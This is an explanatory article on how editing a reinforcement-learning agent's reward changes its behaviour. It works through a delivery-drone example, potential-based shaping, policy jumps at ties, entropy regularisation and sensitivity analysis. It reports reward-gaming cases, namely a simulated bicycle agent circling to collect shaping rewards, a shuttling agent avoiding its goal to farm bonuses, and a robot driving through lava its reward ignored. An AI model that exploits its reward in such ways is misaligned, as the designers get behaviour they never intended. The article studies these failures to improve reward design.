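# Changing a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour by changing its reward: why the effect is indirect, local and hard to guarantee

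## What does it mean to change an agent's behaviour through its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and learns to make the total reward as large as possible. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train walking robots, driving software and video game characters. In much of this work, a person writes the reward function and the agent finds the behaviour. A designer who dislikes that behaviour rarely edits it directly, and usually changes the reward function, retrains the agent and checks what it does.

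A reward change of this kind acts like a tax. It changes how much each course of action is worth, and the agent's new behaviour is whichever course is then worth most, which may not be the one the designer intended. For example, a penalty for flying over a playground can make a delivery drone fly around it, but a larger penalty can make deliveries not worth flying at all.

### The parts of the model

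Nearly all the theory is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), which breaks a task into a handful of parts. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes the MDP as the most widely used model for agents that must act under uncertainty.

A state, s, is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next, such as the drone's position. An action, a, is one of the moves available to the agent in that state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and it accounts for things like wind, other people and unreliable motors. The reward function R(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for that step. Some definitions make the reward depend on the state alone, and others include the next state as well, but the difference matters little here.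 The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At γ = 1, there is no discounting.

Add up the rewards over one run, discounting the later ones, and the result is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. It is a full description of the agent's behaviour, including behaviour in states that nobody has yet seen the agent reach. Since both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the same policy may earn different returns on different runs, and the usual yardstick is the average, the expected return J(π). An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return:

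π* = argmax J(π)

Ranking behaviours by average return can produce preferences that the designer never considered. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Nobody specified that preference, but it follows from three returns that each look reasonable.

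To find an optimal policy, many algorithms work with action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. When the agent acts optimally from then on, the values satisfy an equation that ties each step to the next:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q*.

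The model defines optimal behaviour for a given reward function but, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), contains nothing about where that function comes from. In practice, a person often builds it from several terms. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a standard simulated walking task, whose reward combines a term for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. A reward change may add a term, remove one or change the size of an existing one.

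### A drone, a hospital and a playground

Suppose a drone carries medical material from its base to a hospital. It receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step it flies, with no discounting. The short route takes 3 steps and always crosses a children's playground. A detour takes 5 steps, and the wind blows the drone over the playground with probability 0.1, without making the trip longer. The drone can also stay at base for a reward of 0.

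Under this reward the drone takes the short route, because its return is 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour's is 10 − 5 = 5. The designer does not want hazardous cargo flown above children, so she subtracts a penalty p for each crossing. The returns become 7 − p for the short route, 5 − 0.1p for the detour and 0 for the third option.

| Policy | Steps | Chance of crossing | Expected return | At p = 1 | At p = 3 |
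|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 3 | 1 | 7 − p | 6 | 4 |
| Detour | 5 | 0.1 | 5 − 0.1p | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Stay at base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-route example simplifies Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's windy-drone task, which appears in Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024), *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their drone moves on a windy grid, going in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. It gets 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses 1 point in every other cell. Even in the best case, avoiding the playground makes its path almost twice as long as the optimal one. Abbas and colleagues ask how anyone could express the balance between speed and contamination as a number, and they use a logical obligation on the policy instead. The three-route example keeps the problem of balancing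 the two but is small enough to solve by hand.

### From an edited reward to new behaviour

The penalty applies only to the step over the playground, but the drone chooses its route earlier, at base. We can trace the penalty's effect on that choice by working backwards from the hospital. The last step of the short route is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The step before it costs 1 plus the penalty p and leads to that 9, so its value is 8 − p. The first step out of base costs another 1, which leaves 7 − p. The penalty can affect a decision only at base, because the drone has no alternative at the later steps.

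With p = 1 the values at base are 6, 4.9 and 0. The edit has lowered the value of both routes without changing what the drone does. With p = 3 the values are 4, 4.7 and 0, and the drone flies the detour. The edited reward gives new values, the new values give a policy (which may be the same as the old one), and running that policy in the environment gives the behaviour the designer sees. The effect is indirect because the designer controls only the reward.

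Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, a system that uses language models to write reward functions, put the chain into one line:

π_R = 𝒜(ℰ, R)

The policy π_R is whatever the learning algorithm 𝒜 produces from the reward R in the environment ℰ, so the same reward can produce a different policy if the algorithm or environment changes. A separate function, F, scores how well the policy does the task. The designer wants a high F(π_R) but can adjust only R. Liu and colleagues also write that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned", since the reward is the only task-specific signal in what the agent maximises. That claim is stronger than their own formula supports, because the policy in the formula also depends on 𝒜 and ℰ.

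In practice, the behaviour a reward produces also depends on the learning algorithm. For the drone, anyone can list the three policies and pick the best. Nobody can do this for a robot with continuous joint angles, so designers rely on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its policy gradually from experience. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2021) notes that such algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy. A designer can therefore write a correct reward and still get the wrong behaviour. According to the paper, the designer has to work out which reward function would lead this particular algorithm to a satisfactory policy, which is harder than working out which policy is optimal.

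The environment adds further uncertainty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises a setting in which the agent does not know its environment at the start. The agent optimises a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer prefers, and learns about the environment as it settles on a policy. The environment then produces an outcome with some probability. To predict the effect of editing the reward, the designer has to predict what the agent will learn, which policy it will settle on and how likely each outcome is.

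It is no easier to go in the other direction and work out from the reward numbers what conduct they imply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022), in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, think this is feasible for an agent with a simple model but difficult once the model grows. Their example is an autonomous vehicle whose reward in effect permits it to put other road users at risk to lower the risk to its passengers. Such a permission can arise from the way several terms of the reward function combine, even if no single line states it, so the designer may not know it is there or whether a given edit has removed it.

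### Two senses in which the effect is local

The word "local" covers two different limits on what a reward change does, and it helps to keep them apart.

A reward function scores single steps, but what people require of an agent usually concerns whole runs, or the pattern across many runs. Suppose the hospital's rule is that at most one flight in ten may cross the playground. The designer can't enter that limit in the drone's reward and can only set p, the penalty for each crossing. The three policies cross the playground on every flight, on a tenth of flights, or never, and the designer has to find a value of p that happens to select the right one.

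Makarova and Abbas describe a richer case, a home-care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps them in and out of the shower and prepares breakfast. A reward for finishing these tasks quickly is simple to write. The household, though, expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast every day except fasting days, and it is fine to let the person linger over coffee. Each of these is a fact about order, frequency or exceptions. Any single step of the robot's day, scored on its own, looks much the same whether the expectation holds or not. (A designer can sometimes get round this by putting more history into the state, so that the step "serve breakfast" differs according to whether the shower has happened. The reward function then has to price every such case.)

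*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) reports a controlled study in which even expert practitioners typically designed reward functions myopically, by judging how good each state-action pair was relative to the others. The algorithms optimise the total reward accumulated over time, so step scores that look sensible relative to one another can define a task that nobody intended, as the driving example with its one crash in ten suggests.

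The other limit is that when a reward change works, the designer knows only that it works in the environment and at the values tested. With p = 3, the drone flies the detour. But if the wind picks up and blows it over the playground on half of those flights, the detour's return falls to 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, while the short route's is still 4. Once the agent has learned the task again, it flies over the playground every time, even though the penalty hasn't changed. A designer who has seen 3 work might also reasonably guess that 60 would work better, but at 60, in the original wind, the detour returns −1, so the drone stays at base and delivers nothing to the hospital.

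Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the first kind of surprise with an experiment. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that produces this behaviour in a training map of dirt, grass and targets. The test map also contains lava, which her reward does not penalise, and a robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through it. More testing on the first map could not have revealed the omission, because rewards with and without a lava penalty lead to identical behaviour where there is no lava.

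The usual way to check a new reward is to train a policy on it and watch some runs. Muslimani and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of computation, and that designers who repeat it can end up with a reward tuned to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment. The runs are also a small sample. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work by Amitai and Amir for the point that a few trajectories cannot easily summarise a general policy, which makes its performance in other contexts hard to predict. These problems affect any agent with too many policies to list, but not the drone, which has three policies and a formula for each.

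### Why designers reach for the reward first

Despite these difficulties, changing the reward is a popular method, partly because the reward defines the task. The learning algorithm is general-purpose, and physics or a simulator mostly determines the environment's transitions. If the agent is doing the wrong task, the reward function is the obvious place to look for the mistake.

The reward function is also easy to edit. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a large set of network weights, and no one knows which of them to alter to keep a drone away from a playground. But the reward function may be a few lines of code with named terms, and a designer can change it without looking inside the policy or understanding how the policy works.

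Every standard reinforcement-learning algorithm takes a reward function as input, so the designer can change the reward without changing the algorithm. This is convenient enough that even methods proposed as alternatives make use of it. For example, Roy and colleagues propose letting designers state limits on behaviour directly instead of tuning penalties by hand. Their method then converts the limits into penalty terms with automatically adjusted weights and passes the resulting reward to an ordinary algorithm.

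Changing an agent's behaviour through its reward draws on the reward hypothesis, the idea that goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Muslimani and colleagues quote this hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook. Anyone who accepts it will tend to treat unwanted behaviour as a sign that the reward signal is wrong. Roy and colleagues observe that even if the hypothesis is true, the reward function for a rich behaviour need not be simple, and may be too complex for a person to devise.

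Practitioners seem to share the view that editing the reward is the most common way to change an agent's behaviour, though no count across the field appears to exist. The most direct support comes from Roy and colleagues, several of whom did the work at a laboratory of the games company Ubisoft. They write that practitioners "most often" specify behaviour by engineering the reward by hand. In their description, the engineer characterises the desired behaviour, writes a reward function whose optimal policy should match it, trains an agent, checks what the agent does, and usually has to repeat the process. They give no figures and are arguing for a different method, so their claim is an informed impression. It is consistent with a survey of autonomous-driving papers by Knox and colleagues, which found that designers in that field commonly add extra reward terms to guide learning.

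## Which reward changes alter the policy, and by how much?

A designer who adds a reward term to guide learning usually wants the agent to learn the same task faster. Some changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged, and theorists can specify exactly which ones. A designer who wants new behaviour can start by ruling these changes out, because they cannot produce it.

### Edits that change nothing

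The simplest reward change that keeps the same policy optimal is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Doubling all rewards doubles the expected return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The drone's three returns of 7, 5 and 0 become 14, 10 and 0, and it still takes the short route.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the policy if the agent can influence how long a run lasts, because the agent receives the constant more times in a longer run. If the drone gets an extra 2 for every step it flies, its reward per step rises from −1 to 1. The five-step detour then returns 15 and the three-step route returns 13, so the drone prefers the detour only because it is longer. If runs never end and the discount factor γ is below 1, a constant k adds k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change.

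Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of safe edits. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. For example, if Φ is minus the distance to a goal, a step towards the goal earns a bonus and a step away incurs a penalty of about the same size. The online notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in 2025, trace a similar result to a 1975 work by Porteus.

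The proof takes one line of algebra. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the extra rewards over a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. With the discounting included, their sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state in the middle of the run appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and γᴺΦ(s_N). The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

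The same thing happens at each decision along the way. Klassen (2016), in slides that present the 1999 paper under its own title, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal action values and rearranges. The result is the corresponding equation for the shaped task, which means that

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount depends on the state but not the action, so the action with the highest value stays the same. The identity holds for any policy, including bad ones, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible return before the edit also falls 0.1 short after it. This matters for learning algorithms that stop short of the optimum.

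Runs that end need more care, because γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes and the agent's actions may determine where the run ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first state has a potential of 1,000 and the second has a potential of 10, the rewards with shaping are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

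Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step of a run, but he found that this only moves the problem to the states one step before the end. Setting Φ to zero at whichever state the run stops in solves the problem, whether the run reaches a goal or hits a time limit. A state that ends one run can keep its usual potential in runs that continue through it.

Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still help the agent find that policy faster. If the potential equals the optimal value of each state, meaning the best expected return from there, then the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere, and the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Nobody knows these values in advance, but a rough estimate can help. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent started in one corner, had to reach the opposite one and received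 a reward of −1 for each step. Its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The researchers estimated that the agent would progress about 0.8 squares per step, so they used minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8 as the potential. This shaping substantially reduced learning time.

A bad potential can slow learning and waste the agent's exploration, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), although the damage is limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. A designer who stops training early may still see different behaviour, since the theorem applies to the policy at the end of successful learning.

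### A bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of what can go wrong without a potential is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no punishment for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

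Klassen reduces the problem to four states in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. An agent that starts on the far left and goes straight to the goal makes three moves at −1 and then receives 100, for a return of 97.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each rightward move between the four states. Going straight to the goal now returns 106. But a move right now earns 2 and a move left loses 1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth gains 1 on every round trip and can eventually earn more than 106. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent does best to avoid it.

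A potential of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states gives the same bonus for moves to the right but subtracts 3 for moves to the left. A round trip now returns −2, as it did under the original reward. Klassen also gives the goal a potential of 9, so the direct ride returns 97 + 9 − 0 = 106. The extra 9 doesn't change which policy is best here, because there is no discounting and only one end state, so every run that finishes collects the same 9. If γ were below 1, the agent would receive more of it by arriving sooner, so the potential at the goal would have to be 0.

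With a potential-based reward, the bicycle agent would have lost on the outward half of the circle whatever reward it had gained on the inward half. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to added rewards that are not potential-based.

### Why a safe edit cannot fix bad behaviour

The shaping theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. This helps a designer who wants the agent to find that policy sooner, but not the drone's designer, who wants a different route.

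Suppose she writes her playground penalty as a potential, with Φ equal to −3 over the playground and 0 elsewhere. The drone loses 3 when it enters the playground and gets 3 back when it leaves. Its returns are still 7, 5 and 0, so it still carries its hazardous cargo over the children. A penalty can move the drone to another route only if the drone doesn't get it back on leaving the playground, and such a penalty is not potential-based.

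In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added term is not potential-based, it makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the total of the added term collected between any two states were the same on every path, the designer could pick a reference state and define a potential Φ(s) as the total collected on the way from there to s. So if no potential exists, two paths from one state to another must collect different totals.

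It is easy to build an environment where the added term makes the agent choose the path that is worse under the original reward. If the original reward only slightly favours the path that collects less of the added term, adding the term puts the other path ahead. In Klassen's row of states, one path goes right, and the other goes right, left and right again. Both end in the same place, but the one-sided bonus totals 3 on the first path and 6 on the second.

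The converse is a claim about all possible environments, so an edit that is not potential-based may still leave the policy unchanged in a particular one. The drone, for example, keeps to its short route despite the penalty of 1 per crossing, which is not potential-based. Ng and colleagues allow for this, saying that other transformations may not preserve the optimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Later work has examined what can be guaranteed under such assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the shaping result to describe all transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

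Reward changes that come with a guarantee for every environment therefore cannot give a designer new behaviour. Whether any other change produces the behaviour she wants depends on the transitions and on the rest of the reward. To find out what a playground penalty does, for example, she has to work through the drone's options.

### Where the drone switches

The short route returns 7 − p and the detour returns 5 − 0.1p. These are equal when 0.9p = 2, so the switching point is p ≈ 2.22. The detour's return falls to 0, the same as staying at base, at p = 50.

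| Penalty p | Optimal policy | Crossings per run | Optimal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.22 | Short route | 1 | 7 − p |
| 2.22 to 50 | Detour | 0.1 | 5 − 0.1p |
| Above 50 | Stay at base | 0 | 0 |

The size of a reward change is a poor guide to how much the policy will change. Raising the penalty p from 2.20 to 2.25 cuts the drone's playground crossings from every flight to one flight in ten. Raising p further, from 2.25 to 49, changes nothing, but one more small increase grounds the drone. A designer who tried penalties of 1 and 2 would see no change and might conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

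The optimal return falls continuously as the penalty p rises, by 1 per unit of penalty while the drone flies the short route and by 0.1 while it flies the detour. The slope changes at the switching points, but the return does not jump, because the two policies are worth the same there. Someone who monitored only the return could therefore miss the change of route.

The switching points also depend on parts of the reward that have nothing to do with the playground. Suppose the designer has settled on p = 3 and the drone flies the detour. The hospital then asks for shorter flights to save battery, and a colleague raises the step cost from 1 to 2. The returns become:

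- Short route: 10 − 6 − 3 = 1
- Detour: 10 − 10 − 0.3 = −0.3
- Stay at base: 0

The drone flies over the playground again because the colleague has subtracted the same constant from the reward for every step in the air. The playground penalty is unchanged, but the subtraction lowers the total reward for longer routes more than for shorter ones.

Raising p again, the obvious repair, cannot bring the detour back. At a step cost of 2, the detour returns −0.1p, which is negative for any positive p, so staying at base is always better. As p rises, the drone keeps taking the short route until p = 4 and then stays at base. To restore the detour, the designer would have to lower the step cost or raise the reward for a delivery, though neither looks like the cause of the problem.

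### Values move gradually while policies jump

The drone's pattern is quite general. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how the optimal policy responds to the reward function in an MDP with a discount factor below 1. He measures the size of an edit by the largest change it makes to the reward of any single step. Call this δ. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards before and after the edit, the optimal action values satisfy

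|Q*₁(s, a) − Q*₂(s, a)| ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

for every state and action. Xu notes that this is a standard result. The reasoning is that each step's reward changes by at most δ, so the return changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the values can move by up to ten times the edit, and at γ = 0.99 by up to a hundred times. The bound can be loose, but it rules out sudden jumps in value.

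No similar bound exists for the policy, because the agent picks the action with the highest value, and a small change in values can change which action that is. By Xu's continuity theorem, the policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has exactly one best action under the present reward and all rewards close to it. When the agent has a finite list of actions, it can't move gradually from one to another, so continuity means that small enough reward changes don't change the policy at all.

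How small is small enough follows from the bound on values. Suppose that in every state the best action beats the runner-up by at least Δ. An edit could lower the value of the best action by δ/(1 − γ) and raise the runner-up by the same amount, so the policy is safe as long as

δ < Δ(1 − γ) / 2

With a lead of 1 and γ = 0.99, this guarantees only that edits below 0.005 per step leave the policy unchanged. Larger edits may also leave it unchanged, but the designer would have to check.

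At a tie, when two actions are equally good, the guarantee disappears. Xu proves this by constructing a reward change that is as small as anyone likes and still switches the policy. Say that actions a₁ and a₂ are both optimal in state s₀, and the agent's rule for breaking ties picks a₁. It would be hard to edit the reward first and follow the effects through every later decision, so Xu works in the opposite direction:

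1. He starts from the optimal action values and raises the value of a₂ in s₀ by a small amount ε. The other tied actions keep their values.
2. He solves for the reward that would produce these new values. The equation for optimal action values gives it directly: R_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q_ε(s′, a′).
3. He shows that this reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ) on any step.

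The sum in the second step is needed because s₀ has become slightly more valuable, which would make actions that lead to it more attractive. The constructed reward cancels this effect by being slightly lower for those actions. Under the new reward, a₂ is the only best action in s₀ for any ε > 0, however small. As ε shrinks to zero, the new reward approaches the original one, but the policy keeps choosing a₂ and switches to a₁ only at ε = 0.

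For the drone, this happens at the switching point, where both routes return about 4.78. Adding 0.01 to the reward for the first step of the detour sends every flight around the playground, and adding it to the first step of the short route instead sends every flight across. Choosing at random between tied actions does not help much. Xu shows that if the agent chooses evenly among m tied actions, a tiny change to the reward can still shift (m − 1)/m of the probability at once, which is at least half.

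These jumps are constrained, because the set of optimal actions is upper hemi-continuous. This means that an action that stays optimal as the reward approaches a limit is also optimal at that limit. The short route is optimal at every penalty just below 2.22 and the detour at every penalty just above it, so both are optimal at exactly 2.22. A small edit to the reward can therefore remove actions from the optimal set, but it can't add one that was clearly worse. Near p = 2.22, for example, no slight change to the reward will make the drone stay at base, because that option is 4.78 behind.

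This gives the designer a weak guarantee. After an edit of size δ, the new optimal policy's return under the old reward is within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the best. But policies with almost the same return can behave very differently, and the designer cares about the route the agent takes. At p = 2.2, the detour returns 4.78 and the short route 4.80, yet one policy exposes children to the cargo on ten times as many flights as the other.

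In the drone example, only two values of p produce an exact tie, and a designer is unlikely to hit either by accident. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, expect such cases to be rare in general. They describe the relationship between rewards and optimal policies as mostly piecewise continuous, with sparse jumps between the pieces, and write that they have not seen exceptions in practice. They offer this as motivation for a learning method and did not measure it, but it is consistent with the drone example and the theorems.

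Ties are much more common when much of the agent's behaviour doesn't affect its reward. If an agent earns 1 for a correct answer and nothing else counts, all the ways of reaching that answer are tied. Xu argues that this is normal when language models generate text, since many wordings are equally acceptable. An edit to the reward can surprise its designer even without an exact tie, because it can reverse the ranking of any two policies whose returns differ by less than the size of the edit.

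When several policies are equally good on the main task, the designer can use a very small extra reward to select one of them without reducing performance on that task. Xu calls this the tie-breaker effect. If the drone's detour took three steps, like the short route, the returns would be 7 − 0.1p and 7 − p, and any penalty above zero and below 70 would send the drone around the playground. The designer would hardly need to tune p. In the original example, tuning is harder because the safer route takes two more steps, which the penalty has to outweigh.

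### Smoothing the response with randomness

One way to get rid of the jumps is to reward the agent for being unpredictable. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy of the policy to the reward at each step, where α is a positive number known as the temperature. The optimal policy then no longer picks the best action every time. It chooses each action with a probability that grows with its value:

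π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

The sum is over all the actions b available in s, and Q now includes the entropy bonuses the agent can expect later. Two actions with equal values get equal probabilities, and if one becomes slightly better, its probability rises slightly. Xu proves that if an edit changes no step's reward by more than δ, the action probabilities in any state move by at most

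δ / (2α(1 − γ))

Here the distance between two sets of action probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no action has a positive probability in both.

The drone's only real choice is at base, so we can put its returns directly into the formula for π. The table shows the share of runs on which it takes the short route.

| Penalty p | No entropy term | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
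|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 2.22 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 8% | 44% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.1% | 33% |

At α = 1 the policy changes gradually with p, so the designer can see the effect of each adjustment. However, the drone keeps doing things she has penalised. At p = 3 it still takes the short route on a third of its runs. Including the detours on which the wind pushes it off course, it crosses the playground on about 40% of runs, compared with 10% without the entropy term. The average return drops only from 4.7 to 4.44, so it again reflects little of the change in behaviour. Xu likewise says that a policy of this kind gives up some reward, acts less decisively and may put noticeable probability on actions that are subtly flawed but score almost as well as the best.

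At α = 0.1, the drone behaves nearly optimally at p = 3, but the share of short routes falls steeply between p = 2 and p = 2.5, from 88% to 8%. The change is mathematically continuous, but a designer who tries one value and then the other will hardly be able to tell it from a jump.

Xu's bound has the same weakness. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(2α(1 − γ)) is 500. The distance between two policies cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for any edit larger than 0.002. A designer can tighten the bound by raising α, which makes the agent more random, or by lowering γ, which makes it more short-sighted and changes the task. The bound describes the worst case, and a particular agent may respond much less, but the designer cannot rely on that without testing that agent.

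Under entropy regularisation, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant no longer leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying them by ten while keeping α fixed has the same effect as dividing α by ten, which makes the policy more deterministic. Potential-based shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, and this amount cancels out in the formula for π.

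### Calculating how far a reward can move

If a designer cannot easily avoid the jumps, it helps to know where they are. Operations researchers, who use MDPs to plan things like stock levels and equipment replacement, find them with sensitivity analysis. They usually know the structure of their problem but have to estimate some of its costs, so they want to know how wrong an estimate can be before the recommended policy stops being the best. A designer can similarly ask how far a reward term can be adjusted before the best policy changes.

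Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, study rewards that are a fixed part plus a weighted sum of uncertain parameters. Many hand-written reward functions have this form, with one weight for each term. Tan and Hartman solve the task once, which avoids solving it again for many values of each parameter, a slow process when the task is large. For every state and every alternative action, they then calculate c, the value the agent would lose by taking the alternative once and returning to the optimal policy, and b, the rate at which this loss changes as the parameter moves. The loss reaches zero when the parameter has moved by −c/b, and the policy switches at the nearest such point in each direction.

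The method finds the drone's switching points from a single solution at p = 3. There, the detour's return is 0.7 higher than the short route's. This difference shrinks by 0.9 for each unit that p falls, so the drone switches to the short route at p = 3 − 0.7/0.9 ≈ 2.22. The detour's return is also 4.7 higher than that of staying at base. This difference shrinks by 0.1 for each unit that p rises, so the drone switches to staying at base at p = 3 + 4.7/0.1 = 50.

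Each comparison between the current policy and an alternative is a linear inequality, so the parameter values that satisfy all of them form a convex region. Therefore, if a policy is optimal at two settings of the reward, it's also optimal at every setting on the straight line between them. A designer who has confirmed that the detour is optimal at p = 3 and at p = 40 does not have to test the values in between.

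Tan and Hartman's main example is a shop that decides how many items to order. In each period, customers want zero, one or two items with equal probability, and each item sells for $150 and costs $20 to make. Storage costs $5 per item per period, and the shop can hold at most three items. The owner estimates the fixed cost of placing an order at $40 and the penalty for keeping a customer waiting at $100, but she is unsure of both. With these estimates and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to restock fully whenever the shop has one item or fewer and to order nothing otherwise.

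This policy stays the same if the order cost falls by up to 46% or rises by up to 4%. The waiting penalty can rise by any amount without changing the policy, but it can fall by no more than 3%. Two of these margins are narrow because, with one item left on the shelf, ordering nothing for one period would cost the shop only $0.85 out of an expected total of $858.50. A slightly higher order cost or a slightly lower waiting penalty would therefore make ordering nothing the better choice.

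Ranges for single parameters can mislead, because each holds only if everything else stays fixed. Tan and Hartman therefore also compute a joint tolerance, the largest percentage by which all the parameters can be off at the same time. For the shop it is about 2%. For the drone, at p = 3 and a step cost of 1, the step cost alone could rise by 35%, or the penalty alone could fall by 26%, before the drone left the detour. If both can change together, the detour is only certain to remain optimal while each stays within 15% of its present value. If the errors can also vary from one period to the next, the tolerance stays the same or shrinks.

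When a designer can solve a task exactly, they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how far a reward can change before the current policy stops being optimal, and which action becomes better at that point. This requires the transition probabilities and a list of states and actions short enough to check, which are available for a stock-control problem but not for a walking robot. To find out what the agent would do if the reward changed well beyond that point, the designer has to solve the task again.

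## What trade-offs does a single reward number hide?

The drone's reward adds up deliveries, flying time and playground crossings. These have no common unit, so the designer has to give each a weight. The ratio of any two weights is an exchange rate, which is how much of one quantity counts the same as one unit of the other. The sum contains these rates whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

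With p = 3 and a penalty of 1 per step, avoiding one crossing is worth three steps. A delivery is worth ten steps, or three and a third crossings. The designer picked p to get the drone off the short route, and she may never have considered whether one delivery justifies flying hazardous cargo over children three times.

The environment also determines how many extra steps it takes to avoid a crossing. The detour is two steps longer than the short route and avoids 0.9 crossings, which is 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 steps per crossing avoided. The drone flies the detour because its reward penalises a crossing as much as three steps. Staying at base would avoid the remaining 0.1 crossings but give up a return of 5, or 50 per crossing avoided, far more than the penalty of 3. When a colleague doubled the penalty per step, the drone went back to the playground because a crossing was then penalised only as much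 as 1.5 steps, less than the 2.22 needed to avoid it.

You can't infer the exchange rate from the drone's behaviour, because the drone behaves the same way at p = 3 and p = 40. The difference would show only in a new place. Suppose the safe route to another hospital takes ten extra steps for each playground crossing it avoids, and the delivery is valuable enough to make by either route. The drone would then cross a playground at p = 3 but take the safe route at p = 40.

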